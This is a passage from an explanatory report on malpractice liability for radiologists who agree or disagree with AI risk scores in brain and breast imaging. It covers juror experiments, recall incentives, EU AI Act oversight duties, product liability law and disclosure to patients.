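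Participants read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed in a stroke patient and the other for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to death. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed.

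| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist fared almost 20 percentage points worse after disagreeing with a correct AI than with no AI. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave little protection, and the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance in groups of this size.

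Telling participants the AI's error rates helped the defence. Perhaps they reasoned that if the AI's all-clears are seldom wrong, a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. Bernstein says knowing about errors also makes people more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict the AI, though Brown University gives no percentage for that scenario.

In a breast screening case, the two sides would probably argue about which error rate to present. A defence lawyer could point out that the panel in ScreenTrustCAD found cancer at that screen in only 1% of the women whom the software alone had flagged. The patient's lawyer could answer that at least 28% of women in MASAI's top 1% had cancer. Both figures are accurate, but they describe different thresholds and circumstances. The fairest comparison would use women whose scores and earlier images resembled the patient's.

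### Reading twice

The same group's second experiment tested whether the order of reading matters. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old emergency patient whose brain scan the AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and doctors gave a blood-thinning drug to the patient, who suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it.

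In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the images once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%), still a majority, when she read them twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient, but the counts give 41%. The radiologist who read the images twice also formed her own opinion before seeing the AI's result, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

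AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist legally when the AI misses the abnormality. In the Milan mammography experiment, forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result made almost no difference, so reading in that order might help the radiologist in court without doing much for the patient.

These experiments are good evidence of how ordinary Americans react to a short description, but weaker evidence of how a trial would end. The participants heard no expert witnesses and did not debate the case with other jurors. In England, a judge sitting alone normally decides a clinical negligence claim. Neither experiment involved screening, where the radiologist might have correctly dismissed dozens of similar flags that month.

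### How fear of liability could lead to needless recalls

A woman might sue a radiologist who dismissed a cancer the AI had flagged, but she is unlikely to sue one who recalled her needlessly. Grayson Baird, who co-authored both experiments, told Penn State that this pushes radiologists to agree with the AI, and that patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

The formula for GPs' referral thresholds shows how large the effect might be. To the benefit *B* and the cost *C*, add *L*, the weight that a radiologist gives to her own legal risk if she dismisses a flag and the woman turns out to have cancer. She will recall a flagged woman when

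p > C / (B + L + C).

If a programme accepts one cancer per 20 recalls, *B* is 19 times *C* and the recall threshold is a 5% risk of cancer. A radiologist who weighs her legal risk as heavily as the benefit to the patient will recall at a cancer risk of 2.6%, or at 1.7% if she weighs it twice as heavily.

MASAI's radiologists did not recall 301 of the women whose risk scores were in the top 1%. By the rough estimate used earlier, these women had a 2.3% risk of an interval cancer. Radiologists with a recall threshold of 1.7% would have recalled them all and found about seven more cancers.

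There is little real evidence that radiologists behave this way. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays, and the researchers planted false AI flags on eight healthy patients. Radiologists raised a false alarm in 51.4% of these readings without AI. With AI, they did so in 80.5% of readings if the AI's result would later be deleted and 86.0% if it would stay on file. Most of the rise came from seeing the flag, and expecting it to stay on file added only 5.5 points. When the result stayed on file but came with a box around the suspicious area, the figure was again 80.5%, so the effect of keeping records may be fragile.

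Fear of liability might also encourage doctors to follow AI advice more generally. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. But choosing a treatment is different from spotting a tumour, and the brain-bleed experiment suggests that agreeing with a falsely reassuring AI does little to protect a radiologist from blame.

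Deleting scores would be a bad remedy. It would remove one source of pressure on radiologists, but also most of the evidence a programme needs to check whether their dismissals are safe.

### European rules

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, normally the manufacturer, must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

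- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the article leaves open how much information a radiologist with 25 seconds per mammogram should get. It gives the radiologist the power to override a score but doesn't settle who is liable if the override was wrong. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

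The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). This date covers medical devices that need an outside body to assess them, and gives their makers 12 more months (Mondaq, *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*). Systems already on the market get a grace period (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

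The EU may also reduce the duties before they take effect. Recital 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) would let the Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law, such as the rules on medical devices, already protects people equally well. Recital 8 explains that hospitals and manufacturers, which previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, now have to take measures to support that understanding.

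*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for concentrating on the provider and neglecting design and context as causes of automation bias. It also argues that a duty to enable "awareness" is difficult to enforce. The reader experiments support its doubts about awareness, since clinicians followed wrong advice even after a warning that the system was unreliable. A manufacturer can describe automation bias in its manual, but the hospital largely controls the context, such as how many low-scoring mammograms a radiologist reads in an afternoon.

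Compensation falls under other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without proof of carelessness. A patient must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that later updates introduce, which matters for software whose scores shift between versions. The directive doesn't cover a radiologist's negligence, which national law still governs.

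The directive changes little for the woman with the dismissed high score, because the software worked as intended. It may allow the woman with the low score to seek compensation without blaming the radiologist, but she would still have to show more than a single missed cancer.

### American and British rules

US law treats risk scores computed from images differently from those computed from patient records. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the FDA regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Software that advises clinicians using other patient information can fall outside FDA regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely mainly on the software. The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance on decision-support software, revised in January 2026.

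A GP tool that lists the symptoms behind a percentage might pass that test, but a mammography score can't, however well the vendor explains it, because it comes from an image. FDA authorisation doesn't transfer the clinical decision to the manufacturer, as the order for Clairity Breast makes clear.

In the UK, ministers decide on changes to national screening on the advice of the UK National Screening Committee. The NHS breast programme has two people read each mammogram, and in February 2025 the government announced EDITH, a trial with nearly 700,000 women, to test whether software could take over some of that work. A screening unit that replaced a reader outside an approved study would depart from national policy, and a patient's lawyer would raise this in a claim.

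In the English case Penney v East Kent Health Authority, which reached the Court of Appeal in 1999, three women who developed cervical cancer won their claims because screeners had passed abnormal smears as negative. Everyone in the case accepted that screening inevitably misses some cancers, but the court still asked whether a competent screener could have called these particular slides negative. A low algorithmic risk score would not obviously change that question for a mammogram.

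### Can one person really check the score?

A common objection is that clinicians are responsible for the decision but lack the means to exercise that responsibility. Many readings take only seconds, the score comes without an explanation, and radiologists may not know how the software behaves on their machine. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" that frees them from worrying about the AI.

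Gitau adds that the problem may grow as clinicians lose practice. He believes that neither law nor philosophy has settled how to divide responsibility between clinician, developer and institution.

Radiologists recalled 141 women whom software would have ruled out, which is good evidence that human decisions protect patients. In Warren's study, arbiters also overruled 74% of the software's false recalls. MASAI, the strongest trial so far, kept radiologists in charge of every decision, so its results can't justify removing them.

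Both points are sound, because a human reading can protect patients even if the individual reader isn't solely responsible for the result. A radiologist can fairly be held responsible for what was visible on the image and for taking a mark in front of her seriously. She can't check a threshold, a software update or the miss rate on a particular machine in 25 seconds, so the programme and the manufacturer, which can check them, should be responsible for those.

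### Professional advice on recording disagreement

Professional advice for radiologists mostly protects their freedom to disagree with AI. Schiaffino and colleagues call AI an optional aid. They recommend that radiologists need not explain an override in the report, citing the lack of evidence that AI improves long-term outcomes. They wrote in August 2025, before the MASAI trial's interval cancer results were published. Those results don't prove a long-term benefit, but the recommendation will become harder to defend as such evidence accumulates.

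Gitau, by contrast, wants clinicians to confirm an AI recommendation explicitly before it enters the medical record, and he wants interfaces that make disagreement easy. Requiring a reason only for overrides would make disagreement harder, because agreeing would be quicker. Pesapane's suggestion that clinicians write one line per disagreement has the same drawback, although one line is quick to write.

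A programme could reduce the problem by asking radiologists to record a reason with one click, whether or not they follow the score, at least when the score is high. It could keep the reason in the audit record instead of the patient's report. A court may still obtain the audit record, but a reason such as "unchanged since 2022", recorded on the day, would probably help a radiologist more than one she reconstructs after the diagnosis.

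### What to tell patients

The AI Act requires that people be told when a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them, but only for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment. The duty does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. In the UK, the Supreme Court held in Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board (2015) that doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in their position would find significant. That case concerned childbirth, and it is unclear how far the ruling applies to the way a hospital reads a mammogram.

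A screening invitation could reasonably tell women that software helps to read the images, whether a person looks at every examination, and that a normal result doesn't rule out cancer. Telling them whether a person looks matters most if a programme adopts decision referral, where no radiologist sees some of the mammograms. This information needn't put many women off, since only 172 opted out of the MASAI trial.

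It is harder to decide whether to disclose the score itself. The score is information about the woman's own body, and she may want a second opinion if her radiologist disagreed with it. But the number alone would mislead most of the women it alarmed, because a score of 10 out of 10 sounds like near certainty of cancer, when nearly all women who get it are healthy. According to AJMC (2026), Bernstein's group has studied how adding AI reports to patients' online mammography records affects follow-up, such as seeking a second opinion. If a clinic releases scores, it should also give the share of women with that score who have cancer and the radiologist's reason for any disagreement.

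After an interval cancer, the case for disclosure is much stronger. Health services in England have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about certain incidents that caused harm. If a review finds that the tumour was visible and that the software had marked it, an honest account to the patient would include both facts. It should also include how many healthy women get the same kind of mark, because she needs that number to judge whether the radiologist's decision was careless.
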